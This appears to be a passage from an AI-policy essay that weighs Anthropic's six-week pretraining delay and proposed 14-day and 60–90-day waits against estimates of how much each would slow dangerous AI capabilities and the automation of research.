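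*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. But Anthropic sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought somebody inside would expose such a trick. Outside evaluators now have access similar to an employee's, and could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

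Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's model puts the effect on safety much lower, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland gives these median estimates of how far different measures would delay AI:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
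| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 for nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 for nearly all white-collar work |

Lifland thinks that the first figure is slightly too low and that all the figures are very uncertain. The last row also rests on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement to a model.

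Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that there will be only six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and the critical level of ability. Six waits would add at most 84 days, and fewer if researchers keep working with older models during the waits.

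The six weeks may still be worthwhile for the security and alignment work done in them, which the estimate of two to three days doesn't measure. But the delay gives governments almost no useful time, because a few days won't determine whether a law or evaluation team is ready. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days could give a state time to issue an emergency order that officials had already drafted. Even five months would cover less than a third of the SAFE AI Act's 18-month start. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, more than the American lead over China allows. He therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while negotiating an international agreement. That agreement needs verification methods, which have the longest lead time on the directors' list.
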